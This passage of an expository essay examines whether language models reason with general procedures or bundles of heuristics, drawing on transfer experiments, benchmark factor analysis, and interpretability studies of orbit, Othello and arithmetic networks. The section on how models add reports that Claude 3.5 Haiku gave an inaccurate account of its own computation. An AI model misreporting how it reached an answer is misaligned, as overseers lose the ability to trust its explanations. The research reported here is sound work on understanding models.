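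These results are strong evidence that much of the transfer comes from abilities acquired in pretraining, but those abilities may still be shared across fields. If playing poker makes a model work through cases more often in algebra, the model probably uses one procedure for both, even if it learned that procedure in pretraining. A model with separate heuristics for algebra and poker should need separate practice in each. Gains from better formatting would not be evidence of a shared procedure, so the useful comparison is with a model that has learned the format and little else.

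Training a model to imitate games comes closest to that comparison. Imitation teaches the model to give long, correctly formatted answers, and it accounts for 5.7 of the 10.5 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained from playing games. The other 4.8 points suggest that practice also strengthened some useful method of reasoning. But imitation is an imperfect control because it can also teach reasoning and, as in the mathematics experiment, damage existing abilities. These controlled experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

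### Networks that start from random weights

A network without pretraining has no existing abilities to bring out, so Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained new networks on abstract sequences before showing them any language, code or mathematics. Simple programs generated the sequences for tasks such as sorting a list of symbols or continuing a string of correctly nested brackets.

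Networks that first trained on a very small amount of this material needed only 55% as much ordinary text, 67% as much code, and 86% as much informal mathematics to reach the same prediction error. When Jiang and colleagues added abstract sequences without removing any ordinary data, an extra 0.1–0.3% was enough to improve the results. They tested networks of up to 1.3 billion weights.

Two tests on small algorithmic tasks also ruled out some simple explanations. Shuffling the symbols within each sequence removed the benefit, so the networks must have learned from their order. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer sharply reduced accuracy, so having weights of a convenient size wasn't enough to produce the benefit.

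The experiments with abstract sequences are better evidence for shared structure than those with pretrained models. Sequences such as nested brackets contain no facts about the world, yet training on them helped networks learn to predict English. However, different sequences helped with different tasks. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10% to 98%, while training on a rule for updating rows of cells was more useful for adding numbers written backwards. The networks seem to have learned a set of reusable parts rather than one method for every task.

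Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, examined one of these parts more closely. They first trained networks with 135 million or 360 million weights to predict what a stack contains after a long series of additions and removals. A stack is a memory that always removes the most recently added item first. If a program adds A, adds B, removes one item and then adds C, the stack contains A and C. The networks were then trained on ordinary text, and finally on questions that require several facts.

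The practice improved scores by up to 3.9 points on MuSiQue, one of three sets of questions, even though the networks were no better at predicting text in general. The gains came mostly on questions where each step depends on the last, such as finding a song's composer, then the composer's spouse, and then the spouse's birthplace. Scores did not improve consistently on questions that compare or combine separate facts, such as which of two films is older.

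Shinnick and colleagues then replaced the stack with a queue, in which the oldest item leaves first. The same operations now leave B and C. This small change removed the benefit, and on the question sets these networks did worse than networks with no abstract training. A stack and a queue take about the same number of bits to describe, and both require tracking a changing memory. If the networks were learning a general lesson about memory, both tasks should have helped.

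The stack task helped most when it came before ordinary text. Mixing the two was far less effective, and adding the task after pretraining gave no benefit. This may be one reason chess lessons and memory training, which start late, help people so little.

These experiments are consistent with the mildest version of the argument's conclusion, that training produces a hybrid built from many shared circuits. They are evidence against a bundle of rules that each belong to one domain, since a circuit learned from abstract symbols apparently helps answer questions about composers. They also show no sign of a single process that improves every kind of reasoning, though networks this small may lack the capacity for one.

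### One factor behind many benchmarks

Comparing the scores of many models provides another kind of evidence. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general factor, *g*, contributed to all their scores. Similarly, AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

Benchmark results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If all the benchmarks ranked the models the same way, one number per model would summarise most of the table. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small set of such numbers. A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each sum, called a component, accounts for a share of the total variance,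 which measures how widely the scores are spread.

For *k* benchmarks, all equally variable and with the same correlation *r* between every pair, the first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1) *r*) / *k*.

If ten benchmarks are uncorrelated, each principal component accounts for 10% of the variance in scores. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 55% and the other nine for 5% each.

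*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in late 2025, applied this method to benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its listed weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

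The second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at computer use and office tasks, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". The remaining components were no larger than expected from noise.

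The size of the first component depends partly on the method. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more strongly correlated than they are. The size also depends on which tests are included. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

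A bigger problem is that models improve over time. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 within categories such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 between them. But Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models' release dates are far apart. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, shoe size is strongly correlated with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, whether or not the tests rely on a common ability.

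Epoch AI describes two ways the world could be. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on very different tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become equally strong at advanced mathematics. This pattern, called Claudiness, is slight evidence for the contingent world.

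### Thomson's many small abilities

The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson had raised the same doubt about Spearman's factor. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) dates his insight to 1914. Thomson suggested that each test draws on a sample from many small, independent abilities, which he called bonds. Two tests are then correlated because their samples overlap. In 1916 he used dice to make artificial scores that showed Spearman's pattern without any general factor.

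Three abilities are enough to see how this works. Suppose chemistry needs recall and arithmetic, contract law needs recall and reading, and word problems need arithmetic and reading. A model either has an ability or lacks it, and gets one point for each ability that a test needs. If the abilities are independent and each is present in half the models, these eight kinds of model are equally common:

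| Abilities the model has | Chemistry | Contract law | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reading | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall and arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall and reading | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Arithmetic and reading | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Models with 2 points in chemistry average 1.5 in law, while those with no points average 0.5. Each test draws on two abilities, and any two tests share one of them, so every correlation between tests is 0.5. The first principal component measures how many abilities a model has, and it accounts for two-thirds of the variance even though no ability is common to all three tests.

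The same correlations would appear if one general ability contributed half the variance of every test and a separate ability for each test contributed the other half. We therefore can't infer from the correlations which kind of system produced them. *Measuring mental capacity* reaches the same conclusion about intelligence tests, finding the two models statistically indistinguishable even though they imply very different accounts of the brain.

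With more abilities, the example comes close to the figures for AI. Suppose there are 1,000 independent abilities and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities, so their correlation is about 0.5. With ten tests, the first component accounts for about 55% of the variance, and the other nine are each small enough to look like noise. The correlations will be even higher if larger and newer models also tend to have more abilities of every kind, as in the quantization model.

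Kovacs and Conway (2019) distinguish statistical from psychological explanation. A general factor statistically explains the correlations between tests, because they can be calculated from each test's correlation with the factor. A psychological explanation would have to identify the processes that the factor represents. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes an earlier version of Kovacs and Conway's sampling model, in which tests draw on some processes that are useful in many domains and others that are specific to one. This model is much like a hybrid, and it also predicts a strong first component.

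*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking beyond the correlations to the expected scores, which could help to distinguish Thomson's model from a general factor. If one factor plus noise produces the scores on three tests, the expected scores of all AI models must lie on a straight line when plotted in three dimensions. Thomson's model does not require this, as the table shows. Researchers could check for a straight line more easily with AI than with people, since they can give an AI model the same test many times and average out the noise. But scores off the line would rule out only the purest version of the general factor, because a lasting strength in one subject would also move an AI model off the line.

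Epoch AI proposes another test, which is to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow the general pattern. A shared process should help even on tasks that no developer thought to train for. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so it is hard for them to decide which benchmarks count as unusual.

A strong first component is weak evidence for a general reasoning process. Such a process would produce one, but so would a large collection of heuristics if the tests relied on overlapping sets of them, or if developers improved many separate abilities at the same time.

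### Why ability is uneven

A common factor also allows large differences in performance between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how well AI agents did the work that the company's researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help about 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code that serves models to users. These estimates cover August 1 to October 18.

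One skill can have very different success rates on long and short tasks, so this isn't necessarily evidence for separate skills. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete a task of 5 steps 77% of the time and a task of 27 steps 25% of the time. Monitoring may also be easier because, if most training runs go smoothly, an agent that reports no problem will usually be right.

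Task length alone doesn't explain the other figures in the report, however. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If errors were equally likely in every hour of work, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 21%, but the agents completed 35% of the tasks of four to eight hours. In March, they completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the 5% that squaring would give. Agents seem to succeed at some kinds of work fairly regardless of length and to fail at others. They may also recover from many of their mistakes. Or researchers may have been more selective about which long tasks they delegated. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers assign could affect the comparison over time.

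If the kind of work does matter, one possible reason is that the agents lack knowledge. Code that serves a large model has to suit particular hardware and a company's private software, which pretraining text is unlikely to cover. Another possible reason is a lack of feedback. Some faults in serving code appear only when thousands of people use it at once, so an agent may be unable to notice them while it works. Training environments that check for such faults are also harder to build than ones that check the answer to an equation. Finally, the two jobs might depend on separate sets of rules, and the agents may have learned one set much better than the other.

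Experiments could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give the agents full documentation in one trial and a realistic simulator of heavy traffic in another. A large improvement with the documentation would suggest that the agents had lacked knowledge, and a large improvement with the simulator would suggest that they had lacked feedback. Separate skills would be the better explanation if neither helped and the agents improved only after much practice on serving code, without getting better at similar kinds of programming.

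The first two explanations are compatible with a general reasoning process, since even a good physicist has to study chemistry to solve chemistry problems. The gap between 79% and 25% is therefore evidence only against the view that general reasoning can replace knowledge and practice.

Differences in scores between nearly identical problems are more informative, because knowledge, length and feedback stay much the same. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In a problem about the number of kiwis someone had picked, the remark was that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65% among the models tested. This is easier to explain if models match problems to familiar templates than if they apply a sound general method.

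The reduction was less than 20% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in that study. Either better reasoning made it more robust to distracting details, or its training had included more problems that contained them. A bundle of heuristics could improve by training on such problems, but it would need new rules for each new kind of distraction. A model that had learned to check whether a detail is relevant should also ignore irrelevant facts in a contract dispute, even if it had practised only on mathematics.

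## What has been found inside trained networks

A network that has learned a general procedure can get the same test score as one that has learned a set of special rules, so some researchers look instead at a network's activations, the numbers its parts pass to one another while it works on a problem. A common tool is the linear probe, which estimates some quantity, such as a planet's speed, as a weighted sum of the activations. If the estimate is accurate, the activations contain that information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly.

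They have used these tools to study whether networks learn the laws behind their data, and whether one mechanism serves many tasks.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also explains tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a series of positions. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly.

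They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 other systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for short formulas, to describe its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

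*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with a simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

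Their more general test, the inductive bias probe, fine-tunes copies of a network on many small artificial datasets. In each dataset the answers depend only on the true state of the system, so a network that works from this state should give similar answers for similar states. The orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had learned piecemeal heuristics. They also gave three 2025 language models, including OpenAI's o3, the positions in an orbit and ten values of the force, without saying that these values were forces. The models' estimates of the missing values were mostly poor, although Newton's law had presumably appeared many times in their training data.

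Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. Fine-tuning can change every weight, and examples from our solar system all have the same star, so the network can fit them without keeping track of everything that matters in other solar systems. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A probe that used only the raw positions reached 0.45, so the first probe relied heavily on what the network had computed. Fine-tuning had weakened the information about speed and distance in the activations, but not the information about mass.

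The narrow examples can't be the whole explanation, because the 9,000 other systems had stars of widely varying mass and the formulas were still nonsense. The probe and Vafa's test also measure slightly different things. The probe shows that the activations contain something close to the force, while Vafa's test shows whether the network relies on it when learning a new task, as a general reasoning process would have to. Still, fitting a probe is itself a way of learning a new task from the network, and it worked. The information seems to have been available for reuse, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't make use of it.

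*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies three design choices that would lead a network to learn Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network started training without any information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after training, its internal map of space was rough. Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed this problem, but small errors then accumulated until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the predictions stable.

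The remaining choice was how far back the network could look. If *r*(*t*) is a planet's position at time *t*, Δ is a short interval and *a*(*t*) is the acceleration that gravity causes, then

*r*(*t* + Δ) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ) + *a*(*t*)Δ².

Newton's method of predicting an orbit needs only the last two positions. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, it learned something like Newton's law, and a linear probe could account for 99.9% of the variation in the force. When they gave it 100, it learned something like Kepler's law. The probe then accounted for only about 90% of the variation in the force, but for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's shape and orientation.

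Choosing the short view required already knowing Newton's law. The result also depends on every system in the data having the same central mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but the network would need at least one more to infer the star's mass. The networks with the longer view made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate predictions therefore did not favour learning Newton's law.

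Both groups trained their orbit networks only on simple orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which made every orbit an exact ellipse, so Kepler's description was complete. A force law is worth its extra complexity when a network must also predict the motion of comets that pass close to Jupiter, tides, or rockets. These studies are good evidence that near-perfect prediction in one domain needn't produce the most general law. Neither study tested whether training on many kinds of motion would produce it, which is the more important question for the argument about shared structure.

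### A board and a bag of rules

In Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as D3 and E3. They did not give it the board or the rules. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the model predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

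Li and colleagues found that probes could reconstruct the board from the activations. When they altered the activations so that a probe decoded a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. But their probes were themselves small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that such a probe computes the board rather than finding it in the activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely removed this doubt later in 2023. They labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and a linear probe then identified the contents of squares with 99% accuracy.

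Othello-GPT has and uses a world model of the board, but the way it calculates the board is much messier. One neuron, a single unit of the network, is active when a player has just moved to A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later parts of the network then have to correct the result. Other neurons handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

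Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe every neuron with a short set of if-then rules. In the layer where legal moves are easiest to trace, the rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. When the researchers switched off the neurons for a particular pattern, the network became much worse at finding moves that were legal because of that pattern, but only slightly worse at finding moves to the same square that were legal for another reason. The network did not lose the first ability entirely, so other mechanisms must also contribute to it.

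The transformer architecture may explain some of this patchwork. A person following a game updates one board after each move, but a transformer finishes computing the board for move 20 only about halfway through its layers, so the earlier layers can't use it when they process move 21. Many rough rules applied in parallel don't need the finished board from the previous move.

The network's representation of the board is surprisingly orderly. A standard linear probe needs 192 directions in the activations, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents (mine, yours or empty). In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that describes squares and contents separately and then combines them. It was just as accurate with 57.5% as many adjustable numbers, and edits based on it changed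 the network's moves as intended. The network has roughly one code for "mine" that works on every square, although it uses different rules on different squares to decide when the code applies.

Training on random games seems to have helped. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on a version of the network trained on championship games. That version could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. Random players reach many more kinds of position than experts do, so variety may explain the difference, but the championship dataset was also far smaller.

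Even networks trained on random games may learn no more about the board than they need. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one kind of network to draw the board, the board it drew was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This is consistent with the theorems about what general agents must know, which only require an agent to make the distinctions it needs to achieve its goals. The partial knowledge still helped with new tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves learned to tell which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

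### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

If the world's structure shapes what networks learn, networks with different designs and training data should come to represent that structure in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that this is happening. They called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Under this hypothesis, pictures and text are like shadows of the same reality, and large networks increasingly learn to represent that reality from either one.

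The proposed reasons why networks converge on similar representations closely resemble the argument about shared structure. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them, so networks trained on many tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find a representation that works for all the tasks, and a bias towards simple solutions narrows the choice further.

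To measure similarity, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to one network and their captions to another. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten other pairs with the most similar activations in each network and counted how many appeared on both lists. If three of the ten match, the score for that pair is 0.3. With about a thousand pairs, unrelated networks would score around 0.01. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision networks, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

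*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two ways that measures of similarity between networks can mislead. Some give higher scores to wider networks, even unrelated ones. In an extreme case, with 1,000 items and 1,000 independent activations for each, a weighted sum of one network's activations can exactly reproduce any list of values, one per item, so each network would appear to contain everything in the other. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each require 900 comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one score is high by chance.

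After correcting for width and depth, the paper finds little evidence that the overall arrangement of representations converges, but networks still match in which items they place close together. Two networks might both place a dog near a wolf, for instance, but differ in how far they place dogs from cathedrals. The paper calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Shared data could explain part of the remaining agreement, since people wrote the captions, chose the pictures, and produced most of the text that large networks train on. The Othello evidence has the same problem. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven different language models all learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways, but all seven had learned from the same game. Even complete agreement about what the world contains would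 not show how the networks reason. Othello-GPT, for example, represents the board in an orderly way but relies on a messy set of rules.

### How language models add

Children learn a short, general procedure for addition that uses carrying. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar procedure in several language models, including Llama 3 8B, and reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead.

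Researchers first located the parts of the model involved in arithmetic by copying activations from one sum into the same place while the model worked on another, and measuring how much the answer changed. A few attention heads, which move information between tokens, brought the numbers together at the end of the prompt. Neurons in the middle and later layers then produced the answer, and about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer accounted for most of this computation.

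Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns, for example an even first number, or an answer in a certain range. For 226 − 68, one neuron might promote all answers from 150 to 180, and another all answers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns. If a third neuron promotes answers from 140 to 160, only 158 fits all three. No single neuron performs the subtraction, and each is useful for many arithmetic problems.

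Nikankin and colleagues then switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum. This damaged the answer considerably more than switching off the same number of other arithmetic neurons, which is good evidence that the patterns produce the answers. In copies of the Pythia model saved at different points in training, such heuristics already accounted for most of its accuracy early on.

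That is the best direct evidence for the bundle account, but the heuristics may be less separate than they look. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that similar models represent a number by both its size and its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Adding two numbers then amounts to rotating around these circles. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could be responding to a position on the ten-step circle. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that small networks trained on modular addition also use rotations. The same computation can therefore look like a bundle of rules when researchers study neurons one at a time, but like a general procedure when they study the geometry.

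In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers. They approximated its workings with features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable idea, and mapped how the features influenced one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer, while another used a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to find that the last digit was 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the carrying method taught in school.

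The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a lookup table, but the model also used it in text that contained no sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict that the year was 1995. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Someone who had studied this feature only on written sums would have thought it was a narrow rule for arithmetic exercises. A rule that covers only a few numbers can therefore still be useful in many domains.

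### Parts that serve many tasks

Lindsey and colleagues found the same kind of sharing across languages. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three, features for smallness and for opposites activated a feature for largeness, and other features selected a word in the right language. Replacing the feature for opposites with one for synonyms changed the answer in every language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Under the simplest version of the compression argument, a larger network should share less, because it has less need to save space. Perhaps a larger network is better at finding what the languages have in common.

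In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that GPT-2 Medium uses many of the same attention heads for two different tasks. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other was to name the colour of one object from a list of coloured objects. About 78% of the attention heads in the circuits for the two tasks were the same. Some heads suppressed the wrong name in the sentence task but did not suppress the wrong colours in the colour task. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they did in the sentence task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

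This is unusually clear causal evidence, because a mechanism taken from one task repaired performance on the other. It also shows that a network can contain a useful mechanism and not use it, much as people in Gick and Holyoak's experiment remembered the fortress story but didn't use it to solve the tumour problem.

Those tasks both involve picking one item from a short list, and the shared mechanism is little more than "copy the right word and ignore the others". *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) examined something larger by training single networks on pairs of Othello-like games. In one pair, the second game flipped only the outermost two of the trapped discs. The networks mostly used one world model for both games instead of two separate ones. A probe fitted to one game could edit the network's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe.

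The networks formed a shared representation of the board even when the second game was ordinary Othello with the square names scrambled. The activations for the two versions looked unrelated at first, but after a single rotation, the directions that represented the board had a similarity of 0.98. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions would score 0.68. The networks represented the game's structure separately from the names, as expected from the argument about shared structure.

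Where the rules of two games conflicted, a small circuit in the middle layers determined which game's rules the network followed. Chawla and colleagues tested this circuit on openings that were legal in both games. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% initially went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Adjusting the circuit could raise this share to 68% or reduce it to 1%. The network therefore relied mainly on a shared representation of the board, with a small circuit for the differences. The description-length calculation favours this arrangement when two domains share most of their structure. But the experiments covered only pairs of games with an 8-by-8 board, in equal proportions and in networks of one size, so they don't show whether the result extends to domains such as chemistry and contract law, which have nothing comparable to a shared board.

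The shared parts researchers have found so far are mostly concepts, world models and small operations such as copying. No study has found a general problem-solving circuit, such as one that proposes plans in both chemistry and law. The evidence is strong for the weakest version of the argument's conclusion, that some parts serve many domains, but much weaker for a shared problem-solving method.

### Pattern matching in people

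Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, question whether human reasoning rests on proper world models, as critics of language models often assume when they contrast it with the models' pattern matching. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems with two possible answers. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Turning around doesn't change the answer. If people reason from an abstract model of directions, replacing Chicago with a painting should make no difference either.

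Both people and models did worse with nearby objects, such as paintings, than with distant places, such as cities. If Ali turns on the stove while the soup is on the table, the soup should get colder, but both people and models often got this wrong. Overall, people were right 71% of the time. A second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, so inattention is not the main reason for the errors.

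Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models and found some neurons that responded to the abstract structure of a problem and others to its content. Changing the content neurons had the greater effect on how closely a model's answers resembled people's. They conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models.

This matters for the argument because humans are its main example of a general reasoner. If ordinary human thought depends this much on content, a mind can be broadly competent without an abstract procedure for everything. But the experiment measured resemblance to people, which includes making the same mistakes, so the neurons responsible for that resemblance may not be the ones that produce correct answers. The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 with 90% and GPT-5.2 with 87%, resembled people less. The engineers who planned the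 Moon landings wrote out equations and checked them instead of relying on quick intuitive answers. People can apply this method to almost anything, but they have to learn it.

### How much of a network anyone can explain

The networks in the most detailed studies are small or old. Othello-GPT has 25 million weights, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku are from 2024. None was trained to reason at length before answering, which is a serious gap because a general procedure is most likely to help in models that write out their reasoning. Such a procedure would also be spread over thousands of tokens, while most circuit studies explain the choice of a single next token.

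The explanations are also partial. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they probably make the model look tidier than it is. Singh and colleagues could describe fewer than half of the neurons in one layer of a network that plays a single board game. The unexplained parts might be more special rules, a distributed general procedure, or the kind of fractured representation that Kumar and colleagues found in networks trained to draw one picture.

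Nobody has yet fully explained how a large language model works. Translating a model's internal activity into text is a less demanding goal, and methods exist for doing it, though the translations can be wrong. Such translations could show that a model represents a constraint in both a chemistry problem and a contract dispute, but they wouldn't by themselves show that it uses the same mechanism for both.

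### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing an AI system by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. This test doesn't require looking inside the system.

Most of the ingredients existed by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had realised in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Nobody had the idea that matter curves space and time, or the equations that describe how.

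The date also helps to check whether a system is only imitating earlier work. In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds, but the finished theory gives about 1.75. A system that merely extended the literature of the time would probably arrive at something near the lower figure. It would be hard for such a system to derive the higher one from equations that also explain Mercury's orbit.

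Passing this test would be strong evidence against Ruthenis's view that models interpolate between memorised points, since no text from 1911 contains a neighbouring theory with the right equations. It would also meet his remaining demand, which is for innovation. The amount of help the model received would matter a great deal, because asking it to find a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time would reveal the main idea. A preface added later to a scanned book could do the same.

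Failure would be much less informative. Almost every human reasoner would fail the test, and Einstein himself needed eight years after his insight of 1907, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. A system might also fail for lack of data, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what current models train on.

Passing this test would not show whether the system used general problem-solving or methods specific to physics. Physics has powerful heuristics, such as requiring a law to take the same form for every observer, and a system that had mastered them might derive general relativity but be useless at geology. A better test of generality would be to give the same system several problems from different fields whose solutions date from the same period, such as Alfred Wegener's continental drift of 1912 and Niels Bohr's model of the atom of 1913. If it solved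 them all, researchers could try to find the circuits it needed to derive general relativity, switch them off, and check whether it also got worse at geology.
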